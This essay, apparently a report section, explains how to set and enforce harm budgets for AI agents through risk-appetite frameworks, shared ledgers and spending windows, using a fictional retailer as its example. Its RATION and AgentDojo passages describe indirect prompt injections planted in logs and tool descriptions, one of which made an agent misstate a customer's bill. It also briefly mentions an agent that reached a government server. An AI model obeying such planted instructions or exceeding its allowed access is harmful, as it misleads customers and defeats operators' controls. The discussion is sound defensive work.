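A list of separate limits is called a vector budget. *Beyond Code Generation*, whose budgets cover money, risk and human attention, gives an agent only as much autonomy as all three allow. But it also gives a formula that weighs them against each other, choosing the plan that maximises

expected value − λ × cost − μ × expected loss from failure − ν × human attention,

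subject to mandatory rules on security, policy and reliability. The weights λ, μ and ν are for each organisation to set.

Weights can't replace limits, even when they are exactly right. In the retailer's example, the right weights are the shadow prices, 0.72 and 2.8. Task A is then worth 10 − 7.2 − 2.8 = 0 after its charges, and task B is worth 12 − 3.6 − 8.4 = 0, so the formula doesn't determine how many of either to do. Both tasks would be worth repeating without limit if the weight on records were 2.7, and neither would be worth doing if it were 2.9.

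Researchers who train agents under limits often adjust such weights during training. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) notes that this usually controls the average cost, so the agent can still exceed its budget on a single request. Most of these methods also handle only one cost, according to *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (2026), though a web agent incurs several different kinds at once.

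*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) extends one training method to several limits. For each limit, the method works out which actions still leave a way to stay within it, and the agent chooses among actions that pass every check. The agent can still reach a point where it can't finish without exceeding a limit. Suppose the retailer's agent can spend $20 more and disclose one more record, and can finish a case either by refunding $30 or by disclosing two records. The refund stays within the record limit and the disclosure stays within the money limit, so both checks pass, but neither option stays within both limits.

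The budget vector in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* keeps running totals of tool calls, tokens and time, but its risk limit applies to each change separately. If each change has a 1% chance of breaking a rule and the chances are independent, 100 changes have a 63% chance of breaking at least one. Dividing a monthly allowance of, say, 5% among the changes, as Chen does for losses, would cap the total risk for the month. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) also caps the risk of each action but keeps a running total only of resource costs. Its objective subtracts a weighted penalty for risk, which discourages a long series of small risks but doesn't limit their total.

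None of these designs has yet been tested with separate harm limits on a real agent. Mohammadi allows a charge to be a list of harms, but his simulation used only money. *Beyond Code Generation* reports no experiments of its own, the network-operations survey describes its procedure without testing it, and Besanson's tests involved no language model. Ye and Tan tested their contracts, which cut token use by 90% in one repetitive workflow, but they limit resources, not harm.

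The retailer could replay last month's requests under several sets of limits to estimate the drawbacks of separate budgets. The replay would show how much allowance went unused and which limit blocked the most useful work, but not how the agent would behave after a refusal. An agent that had run out of refund money might move on to other customers, or it might start promising angry ones a discount on their next order, which none of the four ledgers would record.

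## Who sets the limit: boards, users, insurers, regulators and past behaviour

The retailer's agent may disclose 30 records a day, and someone had to choose 30 over 3 or 300. Companies already have a procedure for deciding how much risk to take, starting with the board of directors, but it seldom produces a number that software can enforce. Users, developers, insurers and regulators also limit agents, and a system from October 2026 bases some of its limits on what agents have usually done.

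### Appetite, tolerance and limits

Much of the vocabulary comes from COSO, a group of five American associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. Its guide for boards and managers, *Understanding and Communicating Risk Appetite* (Rittenberg and Martens, 2012), distinguishes risk capacity, risk appetite and risk tolerance. A fourth term, risk limit, comes from *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), guidance for banks from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial regulators.

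| Term | Meaning | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk capacity | The most risk an organisation is able to bear | It could lose $2 million before it ran short of cash for wages and suppliers |
| Risk appetite | The amount and kind of risk it is willing to take in pursuit of its aims | It has a low appetite for losing customer data |
| Risk tolerance | How far a result may fall short of a specific objective | No more than 100 records a year go to the wrong person |
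| Risk limit | A number that gives part of the total to one unit or one kind of risk | The agent discloses at most 30 records a day |

A consequence budget is a risk limit in this sense, but boards often begin with a much broader statement. Rittenberg and Martens quote a healthcare organisation that "operates within a low overall risk range" and an aerospace supplier with "near zero risk tolerance for product defects". They call such statements vague and hard to put into practice, though they accept that some organisations find a word like "low" clear enough.

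Other organisations give numbers. A financial company wants losses on bad loans to stay below 0.25% of its lending, and expects managers to take significant corrective action if losses pass 0.28%. A health service aims to treat every emergency patient within two hours, but accepts that 5% of the time a patient whose life isn't in danger may wait up to four hours.

"Low appetite for data loss" has no unit, amount or period. Two directors could both vote for it with one thinking of ten misdirected records a year and the other of a thousand. An agent about to send its 31st record of the day can't use it to decide whether to stop.

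HM Treasury's *The Orange Book*, the British government's guide to managing risk, makes the board of each public body responsible for deciding how much risk to take. Its companion, the Government Finance Function's *Risk Appetite Guidance Note* (2021), offered five levels of appetite: averse, minimal, cautious, open and eager. For data, "minimal" meant keeping the risk of damage from disclosure as low as possible, while "cautious" meant accepting that people need to share data to do their jobs but carefully limiting who receives it. These descriptions help a manager choose between two policies, but neither states a limit as a number of records.

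The reputation levels are in the wrong order if read literally. An averse organisation has no appetite for decisions with a "high chance" of repercussions, while a minimal one accepts only decisions with "no chance" of significant repercussions. A decision with a 5% chance of causing a scandal would therefore pass the averse test and fail the minimal one, although "averse" is plainly meant to be stricter. A manager would understand the intended order, but a language model applying the wording to an agent's emails might not.

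The Treasury deleted the note as out of date in July 2026, according to govukdiff (2026), a site that tracks changes to government web pages. The note had explained that clear statements are harder to develop in public services partly because they can't measure everything in one unit, such as pounds.

### Impact tolerances

*Operational resilience*, a statement from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, requires every firm to set an impact tolerance for each of its important services, meaning the most disruption to the service that the firm could tolerate. The firm must always express this as a length of time, and may add other measures, such as the number of transactions interrupted.

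A firm can find its tolerance by assuming that the service has stopped and asking whether an outage of a certain length would endanger the firm. If not, it considers longer outages until the answer is yes. It ignores the cause, likelihood and frequency of outages. The tolerance has to hold at the busiest times as well as on ordinary days.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which protects customers and markets, asks for the same kind of figure but defines the tolerance as the point at which further disruption could cause "intolerable harm" to any one client or threaten the financial system. Firms had until 31 March 2025 to show that they could stay within their tolerances. The FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026) reports that firms have made good progress but that many would struggle in a severe cyber attack or a major outage at a supplier. According to *UK Operational Resilience Rules*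 (2026), a summary of the findings by the law firm Covington, the stronger firms had documented how they chose their figures and tested them against scenarios.

These rules don't apply to the retailer, but it can try the method. With $50 million of sales a year and a 40% margin, a full day without orders costs it at most about $55,000 in profit. It could lose $2 million before running short of cash, so its tolerance by the PRA's test would be about 36 days. That figure doesn't help decide whether the agent may restart the order service at noon. An impact tolerance measures capacity, meaning the worst single event a firm can survive, while a budget has to limit mistakes that the retailer could survive many times over.

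The FCA's test is more useful because it is based on the harm to the client who suffers most. Sending a customer's new address to a violent former partner could be intolerable for her even if it were the only mistake all year. A limit of 30 records a day would still allow that disclosure, so by the FCA's test the agent should need approval to disclose her address at all.

### From a board statement to 30 records a day

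In the FSB's scheme for banks, the chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer draft the statement with the board, which approves it. The three officers then translate it into constraints for each part of the business. A smaller company would use whoever it has. At the retailer, the translation might go like this:

| Step | Result | Judgement involved | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
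| State the appetite | "Low appetite for losing customer data" | Protecting data matters more than fast service | Board |
| Choose a unit | Records sent to the wrong person | A delivery date counts the same as an address, and needless reading by staff doesn't count | Security officer |
| Choose an amount | 100 a year | This is what "low" means | Board, on the chief executive's proposal |
| Give the agent a share | 50 a year | The agent and the staff deserve equal shares | Chief executive |
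| Convert mistakes to disclosures | 10,000 disclosures a year | One disclosure in 200 goes to the wrong person | Security officer |
| Convert to a daily limit | 27, rounded up to 30 | Work arrives evenly, and three more a day do no harm | Head of customer service |

The fifth step is necessary because the software can't tell in advance which disclosures are mistakes, so it has to limit all of them.

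The result depends mostly on the third step. If the board had meant ten misdirected records a year, the same arithmetic would give the agent a limit of about three disclosures a day. If it had meant a thousand, the limit would be 274. The estimated error rate matters nearly as much. With a limit of 30 disclosures a day, one mistake in 200 would result in about 55 misdirected records a year, while one in 50 would result in 219, more than twice what the board accepted for the whole company.

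The board should therefore see the figure at the bottom of the table as well as the sentence at the top. Directors who have approved a "low appetite" can't object to 55 misdirected records a year unless someone tells them that figure. The FSB also wants information to travel upwards when a bank sets its limits. If the retailer's agent needed 80 disclosures a day to do its work, the board could raise its figure or pay people to handle the rest.

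Whoever passes a limit down through an organization should also explain the reasons for it. Rittenberg and Martens describe a company that lost money because one division ignored a policy without understanding that it guarded against a serious risk.

### Limits from outside the company

Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. Four parties could have prevented this, and each can blame the others. The developer could have built a more reliable model, the company that deployed the agent could have required approval for purchases, the user could have kept control of the money, and the airline could have required a human to confirm the booking.

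Those who could set a limit know different things and want different things:

| Who | What they know best | Why they might want a high limit | Why they might want a low one |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | What they asked for and can afford | The agent interrupts them less | They may lose their own money |
| Payment network | Fraud and disputes across many shops | It earns more when agents buy more | Disputed purchases cost it money and trust |
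| Developer | How the model behaves for many customers | Customers abandon an agent that keeps stopping | Customers also leave after a public failure |
| Insurer | Claims from many companies | Lenient terms attract customers | It pays for losses but gets none of the benefit of the agent's work |
| Regulator | Incidents across an industry | Politicians want the benefits of new technology | The public blames it when something goes wrong |

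### Users and payment mandates

A $50 spending cap would have stopped the plane ticket purchase without any judgement about baking. Users are well placed to set such caps on their own money.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, turns the user's instructions into a mandate, a digitally signed record of what an agent may buy, which can include a maximum price. The records can show what each party saw if someone disputes the purchase, but they don't help a user whose agent bought something they never approved, according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). If a user authorises running shoes for up to $100, the price limit also doesn't stop the agent from buying the wrong pair for $99.

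Payment companies are competing to write the rules for AI agents. Adams (2026) reports in *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group* that Visa, Mastercard and about two dozen other companies have joined an alliance to standardise how agents get authorisation and how the industry manages the risk. According to PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026), the most valuable position in payments between businesses is shifting to those who determine what the paying software may do. But many shoppers still want to make the final click themselves, according to Sataua (2026) in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*.

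PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) argues that a single standard probably won't emerge. The lack of one would weaken users' spending caps. Someone who sets a monthly limit of $200 on each of three payment systems has let the agent spend up to $600 a month, unless the systems share a ledger.

User-set caps also depend on whose money the agent spends. A shopper limits an agent that spends her own money, but a customer who asks a retailer's agent for a refund is also that agent's user, and she would be happy for it to have no limit.

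### What an insurer's terms do to the budget

Besides setting a deductible, an insurer can refuse to cover losses caused by AI (an exclusion) or cover them only up to a lower limit than other losses (a sublimit). Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, released exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to general liability policies from January 2026. These policies cover harm that a business does to other people.

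Suppose the retailer's data-breach policy has a deductible of $50,000 and a sublimit of $250,000 for breaches that an AI agent causes. If the agent emails out the file of 10,000 customers' orders, the insurer's share depends on the size of the loss:

| Loss | Insurer pays | Retailer pays |
|---|---|---|
| $36,100 (most likely) | $0 | $36,100 |
| $500,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| $4.7 million (everything goes wrong) | $250,000 | $4.45 million |

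The retailer can bear a loss of $2 million itself, so with this policy it can survive a loss of up to $2.25 million. It should not let the agent take any action alone that could cost more than that, however small the probability. If the insurer replaced the sublimit with an exclusion, the ceiling would fall to $2 million. Insurance terms can therefore help set the maximum loss for a single action, but they are little help in deciding how many small mistakes to allow in a day.

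Insurance can also loosen a budget. If an insurer pays for part of a loss, the retailer has less reason to limit its agent tightly, because the retailer still gets all the benefit of faster service. An insurer that knows this may require a limit as a condition of cover, or base the premium on what the agent does, as Xu and colleagues propose.

### Regulators

Regulators have so far left companies to set these limits. In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called for the Bank of England and the FCA to run stress tests for market shocks that AI might cause. It also asked the Treasury to bring major AI and cloud providers under direct oversight by the end of the year, according to Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026). The FCA has resisted AI-specific rules because the technology changes too fast, as FStech's *Treasury Committee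 demands AI stress tests as finance sector risks crisis* reports.

General rules still apply to a bank's agents. The PRA expects firms to stay within their impact tolerances whether or not they rely on outside suppliers, so a bank whose agent caused a payments outage couldn't excuse itself by blaming the company that made the model.

A regulator sees incidents at many firms but knows each business less well than its managers do. The FSB warns banks against simply adopting their regulator's or competitors' limits.

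### Limits from the request and from past runs

Developers set limits mostly through defaults, which apply at any company that doesn't change them. RATION, a security system that Du and colleagues built largely at the AI search company Perplexity, shows how a developer might choose defaults without knowing each customer's business.

The design addresses harm that builds up from permitted actions. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction in a log file, causing an agent to restart a service so often that it stays offline.

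Before a task begins, RATION uses a language model to extract any limits in the user's request. These can be permitted values (send the email only to this address), a maximum for one action ($200 per transfer) or a total (three emails). The model's instructions forbid it to add restrictions that the user didn't state. The model also assigns the request to a category of similar tasks. For each category, RATION has a list of the tools that agents normally use and thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something or contact an outsider, and the number of tokens. Each threshold is the 95th percentile of past runs.

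Ordinary software then checks every call and blocks any that breaks one of the user's limits or uses a tool that isn't on the list. When a call would exceed a threshold, the software holds it, prompts the agent to reconsider, and raises that threshold by half. If the agent proposes the same call again, the call normally goes through. A threshold of 10 changes would become 15 after one pause and about 114 after six, so the thresholds slow an agent down but never stop it. Du and colleagues chose this design for tests with no person present, and expect a deployed version to prompt the user instead.

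They tested RATION against indirect prompt injections like the one in the log file. On DTap, the hardest of their four benchmarks, it cut the share of successful attacks from 38.7% to 16.5%. Agents under attack also completed slightly more of their users' tasks, 69.1% compared with 65.7%. On the other three benchmarks, no more than 1.4% of attacks succeeded. With a stricter defence that removed tools from the agent, only 11.2% of attacks on DTap succeeded, but agents completed only 27.3% of tasks under attack.

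Du and colleagues also added the limits one group at a time, on DTap's telecom tasks and on a second benchmark, AgentDyn. The figures are the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Limits in force | DTap telecom | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| The user's limits on single actions | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Also the user's limits on totals | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| Also the list of usual tools | 6.4% | 5.9% |
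| Also the thresholds from past runs | 6.4% | 1.4% |

Most of the protection came from limits that users had stated. The thresholds made no difference to attacks on the telecom tasks. They did help on AgentDyn, but the share of tasks that agents completed under attack also fell there, from 63.6% to 57.3%. When Du and colleagues replaced the 95th percentile with the 80th or with the highest past value, attack success changed by less than one percentage point.

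Attackers who knew how RATION worked and had up to 200 attempts per task raised their success rate on the telecom tasks from 6.4% to 15.7%. They did this by altering tool descriptions, which RATION treats as trusted. In one case the agent looked up a bill of $75.89 and told the customer it was $80. It made no forbidden call, so RATION had nothing to block. When Du and colleagues protected the descriptions, the attackers' success rate fell to 1.2%.

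Limits set by users would also protect the retailer less than they protected the users in these tests. RATION treats the user's request as trustworthy, but the retailer's customers write the requests, and one who asks for "a refund of up to $900" would be setting the agent's limit herself. The retailer's own caps would have to take precedence over any limit in a customer's request.

### When "usual" stands in for "acceptable"

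An operator who sets limits from past runs already has the data and doesn't need to guess what a disclosure is worth. Attacks also tend to change the quantities being measured. On AgentDyn, attacked runs made more tool calls, made more changes and used more tokens than normal runs of the same tasks. The thresholds are therefore a reasonable way to notice that something odd is happening.

Past runs are a poorer guide to how much harm to accept. If new runs resemble old ones, about 5% of harmless runs will exceed each threshold, so software with three thresholds will interrupt between 5% and 15% of them. More importantly, the past runs may have included mistakes. Du and colleagues used runs that nobody had attacked, but an agent can do harm without an attacker.

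RATION counts activity. If a retailer used the same rule to limit harm, the software would flag rare harms but allow common ones, which are usually the ones that need fixing. Suppose the agent sent a record to the wrong person in 3% of past runs. The 95th percentile is then zero, so the software will flag any such disclosure. If the agent sent one record to the wrong person in 10% of past runs, the 95th percentile is one record, so the software will allow one such disclosure in every run.

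The Government Finance Function's note warned against this, telling public bodies not to rewrite their stated appetite to make an existing risk look acceptable. But it also said that an organisation that leaves a risk above its stated appetite, and isn't trying to reduce it, should ask whether that shows its real appetite. The retailer's board could ask the same question about past runs. If the agent misdirected 90 records last year, the directors should say whether they had meant to accept 90, and change either the limit or the agent.

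### Who speaks for the people harmed

Shavit and colleagues argue that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for each uncompensated direct harm an agent causes, so that someone always has a reason to prevent it. This accountability comes after the harm and doesn't give the person at risk a say in the limit.

The standard guidance mostly asks organisations to represent outsiders' interests themselves. The FSB wants banks to consider their customers' interests when they set limits, and HM Treasury suggests that public bodies ask how they assess risks to the public. Rittenberg and Martens ask for less. They describe a company that ignored many health and safety rules because the fines were cheaper than compliance, and criticise it for overlooking the risk that the government would shut it down. They don't favour any particular level of risk appetite, provided that it takes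 account of shareholders' interests and the risks involved. They consider the injuries workers might have suffered only in terms of what those injuries could cost the company.

Of the tests described here, the FCA's gives the most weight to the people harmed, because intolerable harm to a single client is enough. But it covers only clients, so it would leave out the Philadelphia police, who were not Anthropic's customers, and the Australian government, which was not a client of the OpenAI agent that got into its Medicare server.

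The retailer could go beyond the guidance. Before the board settled on a limit of 100 misdirected records a year, it could ask a panel of customers about the figure. They might think it far too high, or might prefer it to slower service. The retailer could also publish the figure, so that customers could compare it with other shops' before giving their addresses. Neither step would help people who have never heard of the retailer. Their protection has to come from the law, or from a rule that the agent can't act towards them without human approval.

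### Approving exceptions

Sometimes an agent needs to go over its limit. Suppose an agent can share at most 30 customers' addresses, but a courier's van breaks down and a second courier needs 400 that evening to deliver the parcels.

The head of customer service will want to say yes, which is a reason for someone else to decide. The security officer is the natural choice because she answers for disclosures. Under the Government Finance Function's note, such a decision in government should come with a record of the justification and evidence, approval from someone with the authority to give it, and extra monitoring where appropriate. Some cases called for a ministerial direction, a formal instruction in which a minister takes responsibility for going ahead.

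The FSB describes how a bank can raise one unit's limit without raising the total, by using another unit's spare allowance or by cutting risk elsewhere. The retailer could do the same. At one mistake in 200, the 400 addresses should produce about two misdirected records. If the staff have used only 20 of the 50 in their allowance for the year, the chief executive can transfer two to the agent.

The record of the exception should state the action, the limit, the amount over it, who asked for the exception, who approved it, why, and when the permission ends. The ledger should still charge all 400 disclosures. Otherwise the total the board sees would omit the largest disclosure of the year. Google's engineers similarly count it as a failure each time a manager overrides a release freeze. In RATION's tests, by contrast, the agent got a higher threshold after every pause, with no approver or reason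 on record.

The security officer should also track how often she approves exceptions. The Government Finance Function advised organisations to document a single departure from their stated appetite, but to restate the appetite if the circumstances were likely to last. If the courier's vans break down every week, 30 is the wrong limit, and the retailer should change it openly instead of repeatedly approving the same exception.

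Some disclosures need approval from someone other than her. If the second courier needed to know that one parcel contained a customer's medication, so that the driver could keep it cold, the agent could ask the customer for permission to share that.

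## How large the budget should be: time windows, fleets and shared triggers

The retailer's board accepted 50 misdirected records a year from its agent, yet the agent's limit of 30 disclosures a day allows 10,950 disclosures a year. The 50 records are a tolerance, the amount of actual harm that an operator will accept in a period. The 30 disclosures are a budget, the total that the ledger may charge before the agent has to stop. The numbers differ because the ledger charges for every disclosure, while only about one in 200 goes to the wrong person. In general,

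average loss from a fully spent budget = budget × (average loss per action ÷ charge per action).

A budget that makes this average equal to the tolerance is too large. At an error rate of one in 200, an agent that made 10,000 disclosures a year would misdirect 50 on average, and more than 50 in almost half of all years. If its mistakes are independent, the retailer would have to cut the daily limit to about 22 to be 95% sure of staying within 50. If mistakes occur at the same rate but come in groups of ten, for example because one wrongly merged customer account causes ten misdirected disclosures, the limit would have to be about 14.

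### Fifty purchasing agents and one price alert

Mistakes can also cluster because many agents react to the same event. Mohammadi's simulation, which counts each purchase against the budget at its 95th-percentile loss, tests this case. Fifty agents buy supplies for different product lines at one company. Each agent may spend up to $50,000 per order and has a limit on how often it orders. The company tolerates losses of up to $250,000 in a trading day, which the simulation divides into 1,000 steps.

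On a quiet day the agents propose about 25 orders between them, each typically worth $15,000. Then an alert about a supplier's prices gives them all a reason to buy. For 50 steps, each agent is 100 times as likely as usual to propose an order, which adds about 125 orders.

With only the individual caps in place, losses exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs and averaged $600,000, or 2.4 times the tolerance, even though no agent broke a rule. With a shared budget of $250,000 in charges, losses averaged $120,000, or 0.48 times the tolerance, and never exceeded the tolerance. With only 300 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.3%, or about one day in 77.

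The 0.48 is the company's average loss, 25% of an order's price, divided by the 52% that the ledger charges.

With 1,000 agents and only individual caps, losses reached 48 times the tolerance. The multiple is this large partly because Mohammadi kept the tolerance at $250,000 as the fleet grew, while 20 times as many agents produced 20 times the loss. A fleet of ten stayed within the tolerance.

The company could shrink each agent's cap as it adds agents, but splitting $250,000 equally among 50 agents gives each one only $5,000. A $15,000 order counts as $7,800 against the cap, so no agent could place one. A shared budget avoids this by letting agents that need to buy use what the others don't.

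Trading firms have had the same problem with much simpler software. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, turned 212 small customer orders into millions of orders in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million, according to the SEC, the American securities regulator. Knight had set a position limit on the account involved, but WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that no automated control linked that limit to outgoing orders. The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to have controls designed to block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds before they reach the market.

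### Reserving and confirming a charge

Mohammadi's ledger makes that check for every order at the level of the agent, its workflow (the group of agents working on one job) and the company.

1. An agent proposes an order. Software outside the agent identifies the type of order from the tool and the address that the request goes to, and looks up the charge.
2. At each level, the ledger adds the charge to everything it has already reserved or committed.
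3. If the total at any level would exceed the limit, the ledger refuses the order. Otherwise it reserves the charge at all three levels in a single step, so that no other order can claim the same allowance in between.
4. The order goes out. Once it has gone through, the ledger moves the charge from "reserved" to "committed". If the order falls through, the ledger releases the charge.

Suppose an agent proposes a $15,000 order late in the day:

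| Ledger | Limit | Committed | Reserved | Total with this order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | $12,500 | $0 | $0 | $7,800 |
| Workflow | $150,000 | $118,000 | $9,000 | $134,800 |
| Company | $250,000 | $226,000 | $18,000 | $251,800 |

The order fits the first two limits, but the ledger rejects it because it would put the company's total $1,800 over the limit. If another agent's pending order were cancelled and released $7,800, the same order would pass.

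The ledger must count a confirmation only once, even if it arrives twice, and must recover the correct balances after a crash. It also needs a rule for when to release a reservation. *AESP* (Wang, 2026), a payment protocol for agents, keeps the reservation once a signed payment has left the system, because the agent could still send it.

Reserving and confirming a charge took 2.6 microseconds in Mohammadi's test, which ran in one computer's memory. A ledger shared by several computers would be slower, because they would have to agree before any of them spent the last of the budget. If each kept its own copy and reconciled it later, two of them could spend the same part of the budget.

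### What a larger or smaller budget costs

Mohammadi varied the shared budget while holding the tolerance at $250,000. The last three columns of this table come from a simplified calculation in which every order costs $15,000 and the losses are independent.

| Budget | Result in the simulation | Orders allowed | Average loss | Chance of losing over $250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $125,000 | 93% of routine orders pass | 16 | $60,000 | Almost none |
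| $250,000 | All routine orders before the surge pass, and 14% of the surge | 32 | $120,000 | Almost none |
| $375,000 | Beyond this size, the risk of exceeding the tolerance starts to rise | 48 | $180,000 | Under 1 in 100,000 |
| $500,000 | Losses exceed the tolerance in up to 33% of runs | 64 | $240,000 | 28% |

The chance of exceeding the tolerance rises so suddenly because the losses on many independent orders average out. With 64 orders, the total loss is usually within about $17,000 of $240,000, so it could easily exceed the $250,000 tolerance. With 48 orders, it is very unlikely to. On these figures, a budget of $375,000 looks like the best choice, since it allows 50% more orders than a budget of $250,000 at almost no extra risk. This assumes that the charges are right and the losses are independent.

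The table doesn't show one drawback of the smaller budgets, which is that once the surge has used up the day's budget, routine orders stop too, until the budget refills. Mohammadi tried letting an authority approve up to 50 further orders per window. This restored work after the surge to 93% and added $75,000 of exposure. The simulation doesn't count approved losses against the tolerance, so an operator that does count them has to leave room for them when setting the budget.

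The simulation also doesn't estimate what the refused orders were worth. If prices really were about to rise, refusing 86% of the surge might have cost the company more than the losses it avoided. A company that expects such days could set a larger tolerance for them in advance.

The retailer can't copy any of these dollar figures, because Chen's tests suggest that the right budget depends heavily on the kind of work. It could find a suitable budget by replaying past requests under several different ones.

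### When the charges are wrong

Halving every charge has the same effect as doubling the budget. If the true charge for an order is $7,800 and the ledger deducts $3,900, a $250,000 budget lets through 64 orders instead of 32. In the simulation, the failure rate is 32% with halved charges and 33% with a doubled budget. An operator whose charges could be wrong by a factor of two can't safely use the extra room the table appears to show.

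A shared event can make the charges wrong for every order at once. Mohammadi tested a surge that also cut the average recovery on an order from 75% to 25%, as might happen if many buyers tried to cancel with the same supplier. This raised the average loss on a $15,000 order from $3,750 to $11,250, but the ledger still charged $7,800. Losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs, while the ledger showed the company within budget.

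Raising the charges when the surge starts works only if the software detects the surge almost immediately. When detection took five steps, losses still exceeded the tolerance in 39% of runs. When it took ten, the higher charges made no difference, probably because the budget had already run out. The agents propose about 2.5 orders per step during the surge, and the budget has room for only about 17, so it runs out after about seven steps.

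The company could instead plan for the bad day by assuming it would lose 75% of the price on every order. It would then have to cut the budget to about $173,000, before adding any margin. But routine orders alone use about $212,000 of charges a day, so the agents would have to turn some away every day to guard against an event that might happen once a year. Mohammadi suggests a compromise: the operator marks in advance the orders that depend on the same trigger, and the ledger charges more for each additional order in that group. Nobody has yet shown how to set those higher charges.

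Switching to expected shortfall wouldn't solve this by itself, because each charge would still have to allow for how bad the order could be on the day of the shared event.

### How often agents act alike

Mohammadi looked for evidence of shared triggers in 38,452 recorded agent runs from two public tests. One of them, AgentDojo, hides malicious instructions in material that agents read while they work on ordinary tasks. Mohammadi took 35 of these instructions that each appeared in at least 20 runs, and treated the runs as a fleet. On average, an instruction led to the same kind of outside action, such as a payment or an email, in 84% of the runs, and the lowest figure was 48%.

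The users' tasks differed from run to run, so the shared instruction is the most likely reason the agents acted alike. In the other test, τ-bench, agents serve simulated customers, and the task largely determined which actions the agents took. That is weaker evidence of danger, because agents with the same task should do the same things. Neither test measures how often all the agents in a real fleet read the same malicious document on the same day.

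Agents may also resemble each other without any attacker. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and compared what was left. If N agents' remaining trades each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

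(1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ².

Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second. Ross and colleagues put the second term at 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model, which implies a correlation of about 0.48.

Suppose the retailer ran 50 agents and each one's monthly losses had a standard deviation of $1,000. If the losses were independent, the total would have a standard deviation of about $7,100. If each pair of agents' losses had a correlation of 0.48, it would be about $35,000, so the retailer would need about five times the safety margin. This is only an illustration, because trading decisions may be more or less alike than mistaken refunds.

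In the experiment, more capable models were more alike. Two models from the same company weren't significantly more alike than two from different companies, but 21 pairs are too few to be sure. Buying from a second provider may therefore protect the retailer less than it hopes.

Ross and colleagues also ran a simulated market. When the agents had accurate information, adding more of them brought the price closer to the asset's true value. In another version, every agent read comments that the stated value was 25–30% too high, along with instructions to trade on the lower value. When language models made all the trades, the average pricing error was five to seven times that of a market of random traders. This result partly reflects agents following the instructions, but that is still a problem for an operator whose agents all read the same news.

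One company's ledger cannot limit the total losses from a trigger that many companies share. Each company could stay within its own budget while an insurer received all their claims in the same week. In the Insurance Business article *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon warns of "aggregated, systemic, correlated" losses from AI.

### Dividing a budget among agents

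If all workflows share one budget, the agents in one faulty workflow can use it up. When Mohammadi simulated this, the other workflows could do only 48% of their work. Limiting each workflow to 60% of the company's budget raised that to 89%. Two workflows could then claim 120% of the budget between them, but the company's ledger still caps the total. Lower-level limits control how the budget is shared, and can be fairly generous as long as the total cap is enforced.

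When an agent hands work to other agents, its budget has to cover their work too. By default, *Bounded Agents* gives a sub-agent a ceiling of at most 70% of its parent's, so after three handovers the ceiling is at most 34% of the original. If an agent has several sub-agents, their spending must also count against the parent's budget. Otherwise, two sub-agents with ceilings of 70% each could together spend 140% of it.

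*Concordat*, a software library for building agents (Sikaroudi, 2026), subtracts a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's, so an agent with $100 that gives a sub-agent $40 has $60 left. In an early version, a parent could increase its own budget by giving a sub-agent a negative allowance. Wang sets aside a sub-agent's limit from the parent's remaining budget and also debits the parent for everything the sub-agent spends.

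Some systems rely on other software to track total spending. In *AIP* (2026), a protocol for agents to prove who gave them authority, an agent can issue a sub-agent a token that lets it spend up to 50 cents. The token doesn't track what the sub-agent has spent. If an agent issued ten such tokens, the sub-agents could spend $5 in total while each token remained valid.

### How long the window should be

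Suppose the retailer is willing to let its agent issue an average of $500 of refunds a day without review, or $182,500 a year. An hourly budget at that rate would be $21, too little for a $38 refund. A 30-day budget at the same rate would be $15,000, which a faulty agent could pay out in one morning. The agent would then have nothing left for customers with good claims for the rest of the month.

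A short window does little to limit the losses from a mistake that continues unnoticed. If the retailer checks refunds only on Mondays, an agent with a $500 daily budget can issue $3,500 in wrong refunds before anyone looks. The retailer should compare its tolerance with the total that the budget allows between checks, and do the same for a whole year. The purchasing company in Mohammadi's simulation tolerates $250,000 a day, which would come to $62.5 million over 250 trading days.

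The way the budget refills matters too. If a $500 budget resets at midnight, the agent can spend $500 just before and $500 just after, or $1,000 within minutes. A rolling window prevents this by counting the previous 24 hours at every moment. A third method is to refill continuously, as Parkinson and colleagues do for access. The most an agent can then use in any interval is

balance at the start + refill rate × length of the interval + any approved additions.

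With a capacity of $500 and a refill of $500 a day, the agent could still spend $1,000 in 24 hours. The retailer could cap spending at $500 in any 24-hour period by setting both the capacity and the daily refill to $250, but then the agent could never issue a $300 refund on its own.

Wang's protocol sets limits for a rolling 24 hours, a rolling seven days and a calendar month, and reserves each payment against all three at once. The retailer could set these at $500, $1,500 and $4,000. The agent could then handle a busy day, but a fault that used the whole daily budget every day would reach the weekly limit after three days. With only the daily limit, it could cost $15,000 in a month. The shorter limits also prevent the agent from spending $4,000 just before the monthly limit resets and another $4,000 just after. However, a storm that delayed parcels for three days could also exhaust the weekly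 limit, and customers would then have to wait for a person.

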